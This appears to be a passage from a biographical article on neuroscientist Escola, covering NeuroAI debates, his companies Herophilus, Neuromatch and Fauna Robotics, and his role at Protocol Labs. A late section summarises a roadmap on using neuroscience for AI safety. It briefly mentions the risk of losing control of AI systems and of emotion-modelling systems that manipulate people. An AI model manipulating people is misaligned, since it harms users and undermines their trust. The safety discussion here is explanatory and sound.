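NeuroAI researchers still disagree about how much language models understand. In August 2025 the US National Science Foundation held a workshop for about 70 researchers and programme managers. In the resulting report, *NeuroAI and Beyond*, Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues (2026) wrote that language models seem to have an internal model of the world, though not everyone agrees. Michael Stryker, a neurobiologist, wrote in the same report that they have no such model. The report also describes them as fragile on many reasoning tasks. Yet the roadmap that Zador and colleagues drew from the same workshop, in a draft dated May 2026, calls the leading models impressively robust within language and notes that they write and debug working software. Zador and colleagues also used one, Anthropic's Claude,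 to help draft the roadmap. The models have improved considerably since then, so weak causal reasoning is no longer a good general argument for NeuroAI.

The claim about robots has held up better. According to the 2026 roadmap, no existing system can make an omelette in an unfamiliar kitchen, and robots often fail when objects differ modestly from those they trained on. These examples mainly show a lack of generality. The authors advocate NeuroAI, and their blanket statement that AI cannot interact with the physical world goes too far. The workshop report mentions robots trained to move boxes or fold laundry, and self-driving cars that have achieved limited autonomy.

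Zador gave an example of the difference on Brain Inspired. When his group trained simulated animals to control their bodies, changing the body by 10 or 20% was enough to break the learned behaviour. But nearly the same genetic instructions build the brains of a Chihuahua and a Great Dane, which can weigh a hundred times as much, and both dogs learn to walk and run. He thinks body and brain learn to work together in stages through development, as a single cell grows into an animal.

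### Virtual animals

Researchers have made the most visible progress towards the embodied Turing test with the fruit fly. They have mapped the connections in its entire brain, about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. Zador and colleagues reported that early simulations based on this map had produced realistic patterns of motor activity. The workshop report cites a 2025 simulation of the whole body of a walking and flying insect, which Botvinick and others published in *Nature*. It also cites a separate study that used a wiring map to identify a circuit for walking.

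These are parts of an artificial fly, and none could pass the test alone. A wiring map cannot produce behaviour without a body for the neurons to control, and a real fly also has to find food, avoid threats and choose between the two. The 2026 roadmap does not report that any artificial animal has passed, but it predicts that a simplified copy of the mouse brain, with about 70 million neurons, will be feasible within five years.

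Passing the test also wouldn't show how the artificial animal worked. A system could behave like a rat while computing in a completely different way, which would make it useful for robotics but a poor guide to rats' brains. Aran Nayebi, another NeuroAI researcher, proposes a stricter test in The Transmitter's *Aran Nayebi discusses a NeuroAI update to the Turing test*, which also requires a model's internal activity to resemble the animal's.

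### Transformers, planes and birds

The most serious objection to the paper is that recent progress in AI has depended much more on scale than on neuroscience. Today's language models use the transformer, a type of network that weighs how relevant each word is to the others, and companies have improved them largely by adding data and computing power. The paper counts attention-based networks among neuroscience's successes, on the grounds that attention in the brain loosely inspired them. Zador was less sure in 2024, when he called transformers "almost a counterexample". He saw little resemblance between them and the brain, and thought they succeeded mainly because they suit the chips that run them.

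He and his co-authors expected critics to object that engineers don't study birds to build better planes. They replied that aviation pioneers did study birds, and that the comparison fails anyway because many AI researchers want to match human intelligence, whereas nobody designing an airliner wants it to fly like a bird. An engineer who needed a machine to fly through dense forest and land gently on a branch would have good reason to study birds.

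This reply works for robots that must handle the physical world as animals do. It is less persuasive for AI that writes software, which may be most useful when it is least like a person. Engineers may also find a different way to reach a shared goal. Christopher Kanan, a computer scientist, argued in the workshop report that the term "artificial general intelligence" now covers two separate aims, automating economically valuable work and building a human-like mind. The bird argument mainly supports studying brains for the second aim. Zador partly agreed in his interview, saying that engineers who build commercial language models do not need to learn neuroscience.

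Richards replied differently in the same report. Birds and planes both have to deal with lift and friction, and brains and AI systems both have to work out which of their connections caused a mistake. The two fields can therefore learn from each other even if their solutions differ. This claim is more modest than the paper's because it does not imply that AI will stall without neuroscience.

Zador and colleagues made the bolder case in their 2026 roadmap, which Escola did not co-author. They accepted that scaling may continue to bring gains, but argued that it will not be enough to close the gaps in physical skill, continual learning and efficiency. These gaps closely match the three abilities in the 2022 preprint. They pointed out that earlier breakthroughs in AI came from new designs rather than from enlarging old ones, and claimed that all of these designs began in academic research before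 industry scaled them up. The transformer is an exception, because a team mostly of Google researchers introduced it in 2017. The history suggests that new designs matter, but not that they have to come from universities or from studying the brain.

Few people openly opposed the original paper. The preprint had criticised NeurIPS, a major AI conference, for neglecting neuroscience, but slides from the 2023 conference repeated both the embodied Turing test and the reply about birds. Zador, however, thought most AI researchers ignored the paper. He guessed that fewer than 1% of people at NeurIPS cared whether neuroscience could influence AI, and said NeuroAI received too little money for anyone to bother arguing against it.

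### Ethics and alignment

The paper argues for making AI more capable. It promises economic benefits and relief from dangerous and menial work, and mentions ethics only briefly. In the preprint the word appears once, in a list that also includes support for commercialization. The paper makes no argument about AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend) or the risk of losing control of AI systems. Escola's remarks on using NeuroAI for safety came later.

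The 2026 roadmap covers the subject in one paragraph. It warns that robots raise new safety and liability questions, that systems which model emotions could manipulate people, and that regulators will find it hard to certify machines that keep changing as they learn.

Zador made a more specific argument about alignment in 2024. Engineers often give an AI system several goals by adding them together, each multiplied by a weight for how much it counts. He considers this too crude because good weights are hard to choose. Animals switch priorities as circumstances change, so even a very hungry animal will stop eating to escape a predator. He wants a robot that washes his dishes but also avoids stepping on him and responds sensibly if the house catches fire. He hopes that studying animals will show how to build one, though he told Brain Inspired that he doesn't think anyone yet knows how brains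 balance their goals.

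## Companies, Neuromatch and Protocol Labs, 2017 to 2026

During his ten years at Columbia, Escola also ran Herophilus, a San Francisco company he co-founded in January 2017. He was its chief executive until March 2020. He writes on his website that he raised $30 million from venture investors and hired more than 40 scientists. By October 2021, another co-founder, Saul Kato, was chief executive.

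### Drug discovery with brain organoids

Herophilus looked for drugs for brain diseases by experimenting on brain organoids, small clusters of human brain cells that researchers grow from stem cells. Human neurons grown in a flat layer lack the structure of real tissue, which limits the signs of disease they can show. Organoids form three-dimensional tissue by themselves, following some of the steps of early brain development. An organoid grown from a patient's cells also has that patient's genes. This is useful for studying diseases that involve many genes, which are hard to reproduce in a mouse.

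The company took its name from a physician who worked in Alexandria around 300 BC. Borfitz reported in *Herophilus Aims To 'Industrialize' Use Of Organoids For Drug Discovery* (2021) that it planned to use robots to grow and test organoids in large numbers. The organoids contained neurons and microglia, the brain's immune cells.

Herophilus started with a bank of stem cells from patients with neurological diseases, and could edit the cells' genes. Automated workstations grew the cells into organoids and measured them in several ways, including under the microscope. Machine-learning software then searched the measurements for combinations of traits that distinguished diseased organoids from healthy ones. Herophilus called these combinations "deep phenotypes" and used them to look for drug targets and to judge whether a candidate drug had a useful effect.

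Organoids also differ for reasons unrelated to disease. If a laboratory grows all its patient organoids in one batch and all its healthy ones in another, the software may learn to recognise the batch instead of the disease. Escola was senior author of a 2022 paper in the journal *Patterns* on finding such hidden confounders. He was also senior author of a 2021 preprint on demultiplexing, in which researchers sequence cells from several donors together and use genetic differences to identify each cell's donor. His CV lists a third paper from the company, the 2020 preprint *Optimization and scaling of patient-derived brain organoids uncovers deep phenotypes of disease*.

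Herophilus worked with the drug company Cerevel Therapeutics to make organoids with an overactive copy of C4A, an immune-system gene, and reported that the organoids showed several traits associated with schizophrenia. It also developed a drug candidate, HRP-12975, for Rett syndrome, a severe developmental disorder in which the brain has too little of the protein MECP2. The company described HRP-12975 as the first new disease-modifying compound discovered with any brain organoid platform.

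Both announcements came from the company, and neither shows that the method can produce a drug that helps patients. The schizophrenia result is especially hard to interpret because an organoid can't hear voices or have delusions, so a difference in the dish matters only if it also contributes to the illness in people.

Herophilus announced that Genentech, a biotechnology company in the Roche group, had acquired its discovery platform and that Herophilus would continue its own drug research. Escola's homepage correctly says that Genentech bought the company's technology. His web *cv* and a conference biography incorrectly describe the 2023 deal as an acquisition of Herophilus itself.

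Genentech received the automated system for growing and testing organoids, the software that ran the instruments and managed the data, the methods for preparing stem cells, and access to the patient cell bank. Escola's CV of September 2024 still listed him as a co-founder of Herophilus "to present", which is consistent with Herophilus having sold its main technology but not the company itself.

### Neuromatch

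In April 2020, a month after he stepped down as chief executive of Herophilus, Escola co-founded Neuromatch, a non-profit that teaches computational neuroscience online. The pandemic had forced most of the field's conferences and summer schools to cancel. Many graduate students learn to build models of the brain at these schools, since few universities have enough specialists to teach the subject well.

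The first Neuromatch Academy ran for three weeks in July 2020. According to Escola's CV, more than 100 volunteer faculty and 200 teaching assistants taught 2,000 students around the world. With about ten students per assistant, the school could offer some individual help. By comparison, Escola's introductory course in theoretical neuroscience at Columbia had about 25 students. He was a senior author of a 2021 paper in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* about the school and its aim of making the subject accessible worldwide.

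Neuromatch repeated the courses in each of the next three years. In late 2020 it also held an online conference, with more than 100 talks and several thousand posters, to replace the cancelled annual meeting of the Society for Neuroscience. By 2024 it had held four conferences and was adding a journal and a scientific consulting service. It later offered a course in NeuroAI.

After the founding, Escola seems to have contributed mainly by raising money. He writes that he raised $2 million in donations to run the organisation, though some of his pages date this to 2020–2021 and others to 2020–2023. He sat on the board until February 2024. He has continued to promote the courses, and in March 2025 he used the words "Do some science! Make some friends!" to encourage people to apply.

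### Fauna Robotics

Escola's third venture was Fauna Robotics, a New York company that makes a small humanoid robot. He dates his role as co-founder to January 2024 in his CV and to 2023 in his web *cv*, where he adds that he recruited the founding team. On an earlier version of his homepage, he wrote that he had helped raise the company's first financing in January 2024 and set its vision. He described its planned products as agile, dexterous companion robots that could understand ordinary language.

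Press reports give a different list of founders. The Next Web's *Amazon acquires Fauna Robotics and its approachable humanoid Sprout* (2026) says that Rob Cochran and Josh Merel, two engineers who had met at Meta, founded the company in 2024. Wessling's *Amazon acquires humanoid developer Fauna Robotics* (2026) also names them as the founders.

Both accounts may be accurate. Someone who helps recruit a team and raise its first money can reasonably call himself a co-founder, and reporters may name only the founders who went on to run the company. Escola's involvement also seems to have been short. By June 2025 his homepage no longer mentioned Fauna, although it still described Herophilus and Neuromatch.

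Fauna began supplying its robot, Sprout, to research and development partners in January 2026. Sprout is 42 inches tall, weighs about 50 pounds and has a soft exterior so that it can stand safely near children. According to Bloomberg's *Amazon Acquires Fauna Robotics, Entering Consumer Humanoid Field* (2026), it can walk, grip objects and dance, and the company expected it to do household chores. A photograph in Fortune (2026) shows Sprout demonstrating its dexterity that January while a person operated it remotely. The demonstration is evidence of good hardware, but it is little evidence of what the robot can do without an operator.

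Amazon bought Fauna in March 2026 for an undisclosed price. About 50 employees, including Cochran and Merel, were to join Amazon. It is unclear whether Escola still had a role or a financial stake in Fauna by then.

There is one documented link between Fauna and NeuroAI. The 2023 paper Escola wrote with Zador and others cites Merel's earlier research on a virtual rodent, a simulated rat whose body is controlled by an artificial neural network. Escola was interested in the same kind of research. He gave a talk on motor learning and "virtual neuroscience" at Cold Spring Harbor in December 2022, and in September 2024 he was waiting for a decision on a proposed ten-year grant of $250,000 a year to study movement with realistic simulations of brains and bodies.

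Fauna may be an attempt to put these ideas into a product, though this is an inference. When Escola describes the company, he emphasises agility, dexterity and language, and does not mention copying the brain.

### Protocol Labs and PL Neuro

By June 2025, a year after leaving Columbia, Escola had joined Protocol Labs as its Neurotech and NeuroAI Lead. Neurotechnology includes devices that record from or stimulate the nervous system, such as brain-computer interfaces, which let people control machines with brain signals. By 2026 his title was Chief Neuroscientist and Venture Partner, which suggests that he also helps with investments.

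Protocol Labs calls itself an innovation network and says it connects more than 600 start-ups, funds, foundations and other organisations. Its brain research programme, PL Neuro, supports neurotechnology and NeuroAI through "field building, strategic investment, and scientific research", according to *Models to Markets*, the first issue of a Neurotech Futures newsletter series made in partnership with PL Neuro.

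Field building means helping a research community grow, for example by paying for meetings where its members can find collaborators. Protocol Labs was the only platinum sponsor named in CCN's *Thank You to Our Sponsors* for the 2026 Cognitive Computational Neuroscience conference. The newsletter series, another example of field building, is a useful guide to what PL Neuro wants to encourage, but it is not an independent source on whether the programme works. Each issue includes a warning that PL Neuro may own part of the companies discussed.

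Ynet's *The Israeli startup that cracked the brain’s code with AI* lists Protocol Labs among the investors in $52 million of early funding for Hemispheric, an Israeli company. Hemispheric has trained a model with six billion parameters on EEG, recordings of the brain's electrical activity from outside the skull. It hopes to use the model to help diagnose neurological and psychiatric disorders and choose treatments. This work is close to Escola's background in psychiatry and statistical models of neural data, but there is no public account of his part in the decision to invest.

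The series also promotes focused research organisations, which take on projects that suit neither universities nor start-ups. According to Neurotech Futures' *Funding and Framing Impact in the Neuro Frontier* (2026), they typically start with $50 million to $100 million and have five to seven years to reach specific goals. One of them, E11 Bio, is developing tools to map all the connections in a mouse's brain. Academic grants rarely cover the permanent team of engineers that such a map needs, and the project would make a poor business because other researchers would get much of the benefit. Another, Forest Neurotech, works on ultrasound brain imaging. Members of its team helped found Merge Labs, a company that launched in 2026 with $252 million.

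Escola showed interest in this problem before he joined Protocol Labs. In December 2024 he recommended an article by David Markowitz that proposed new institutions to speed up what Escola called "intelligence science". The 2023 NeuroAI paper contained a related criticism of US grants.

He later moderated a discussion on funding at Foundation Models for the Brain, a symposium held in New York at the end of March, probably in 2026. Foundation models are large AI models trained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks. According to e184's *Two BCI Events, One Goal*, the panellists said that neurotechnology often takes longer than the five to ten years in which venture investors want a return, and goes beyond what traditional grants cover. Promising projects can therefore run out of money between the laboratory and the market. The report does not attribute any of these opinions to Escola.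 Liam Paninski, his former thesis adviser, spoke on an earlier panel about the technical obstacles, where the main worry was getting enough data of the right kind.

Escola has also given talks on behalf of Protocol Labs. In 2025 he presented *The Protocol Labs vision for Neurotech and Neuro AI* at a workshop run by the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes emerging technologies. At another Foresight event that year, Juan Benet, the founder of Protocol Labs, joined him for a session called *Accelerating Neurotech Breakthroughs*. Escola spoke at the Champalimaud research centre's symposium in Lisbon that October, and the University of Oxford announced a talk by him for July 2026.

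The Foresight Institute's undated *Neurotechnology Workshop* page lists Escola's affiliation as "Inductive", with no explanation of what that is, and lists Benet and others under Protocol Labs. Oxford still described Escola as a member of Protocol Labs in its July 2026 announcement, so the listing is weak evidence that he has left.

On the Foresight page, the organisers also explain why they link neurotechnology to AI risk. They suggest that brain-computer interfaces could help people work with advanced AI systems or compete with them, and that studying the brain could show how to build more human-like AI. The institute held the workshop for these reasons, but speakers did not have to share them.

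### Public statements on AI

Since the 2023 paper, Escola's own comments on AI have mostly been short posts on the social network Bluesky. The most substantial, from 15 December 2024, was a response to another researcher's definition of NeuroAI. He liked the definition, though he noted it was not the one he had usually supported, and said it made NeuroAI "intelligence science writ large". He thought the name suited this broad meaning because the only kinds of intelligence now available are neural and artificial.

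This definition is broader than his description of his Columbia laboratory, which studied how natural intelligence could inform AI. It equally includes using AI to understand the brain, and might include research on principles common to both. But he was commenting on someone else's proposal, and the post does not show that he had given up his earlier definition.

Two weeks before, he had welcomed *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, by Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024), in a post with the words "The magnum opus drops!" The paper is a long research roadmap on using neuroscience to make AI safer, and the Amaranth Foundation, a philanthropic funder, led the work. Escola is not one of its 14 authors, and he did not say in the post which of its arguments he accepted.

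The roadmap starts from the observation that humans, the only known agents with general intelligence, also have qualities people want in AI. They usually cope with unfamiliar situations, explore without destroying themselves, understand what others mean and cooperate. Mineault and colleagues argue that these qualities come from the brain's structure and how it learns, so neuroscientists may be able to explain them and help engineers reproduce them.

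They divide the problem into three parts, following a framework from DeepMind. Robustness means that a system behaves safely when something unexpected happens. Specification means giving the system the right goal, so that it does what people mean even when their instructions are incomplete. Assurance means being able to check that the system is working as intended. AI alignment falls mostly under specification.

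Mineault and colleagues then assess seven lines of research. One proposal for robustness is to model an animal's sensory system in detail, work out why it is hard to fool, and build the same protection into AI. For specification, researchers could try to infer the goals and rewards that guide learning in the brain. For assurance, they could adapt methods for studying neurons to examine what happens inside artificial networks. A more ambitious proposal is to simulate the brain closely enough to reproduce its safe behaviour as a whole.

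An obvious objection is that people are often unsafe. They fight wars, favour their own groups and fall for manipulation, and even great intelligence doesn't make them good. An AI built like a human might have the same faults and far more power to act on them. Mineault and colleagues accept this and reply that engineers should copy only selected qualities, such as reliable perception and the ability to understand other minds.

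That reply assumes that researchers can tell which features of the brain produce the good qualities and separate them from the rest. The roadmap concedes that it is very hard to predict which properties of the brain matter most for safety. Separating them is easier for a narrow ability, such as recognising objects in a distorted image, than for cooperation, which is much harder because loyalty to one's own group can produce both generosity and war. The objection is therefore strongest against simulating a whole brain, which would reproduce the unwanted traits too. The roadmap calls the idea of steering such a model speculative.

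Another risk is that research intended to make AI safer will mainly make it more capable. Mineault and colleagues say they prefer approaches that improve safety without greatly increasing capability, but one of their proposals is to train simulated animals on recordings of real brains and behaviour. The 2023 NeuroAI paper proposed much the same thing as a route to more capable AI. A simulated animal could serve either purpose, so building one would not necessarily make AI safer.

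In 2026, Deep Tech Week's two-sentence biography of Escola said that he uses brain computation to design "more robust and human-aligned" AI systems. "Human-aligned" may refer to systems that pursue what people intend, or to systems that represent the world much as people do, which is one of the research aims in the roadmap. A system could represent the world as people do and still pursue harmful goals. The biography does not say which meaning applies or how the work would achieve it.

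Escola has otherwise said little publicly about AI risk, and even less about governance. None of the papers and talks in his 2024 CV has a title about either subject. He has reposted Bluesky posts about AI tests and science policy, but a repost does not necessarily express agreement. His clearest published comment on how society should respond to AI may still be the remark about universal basic income in his 2020 paper with Logiaco.
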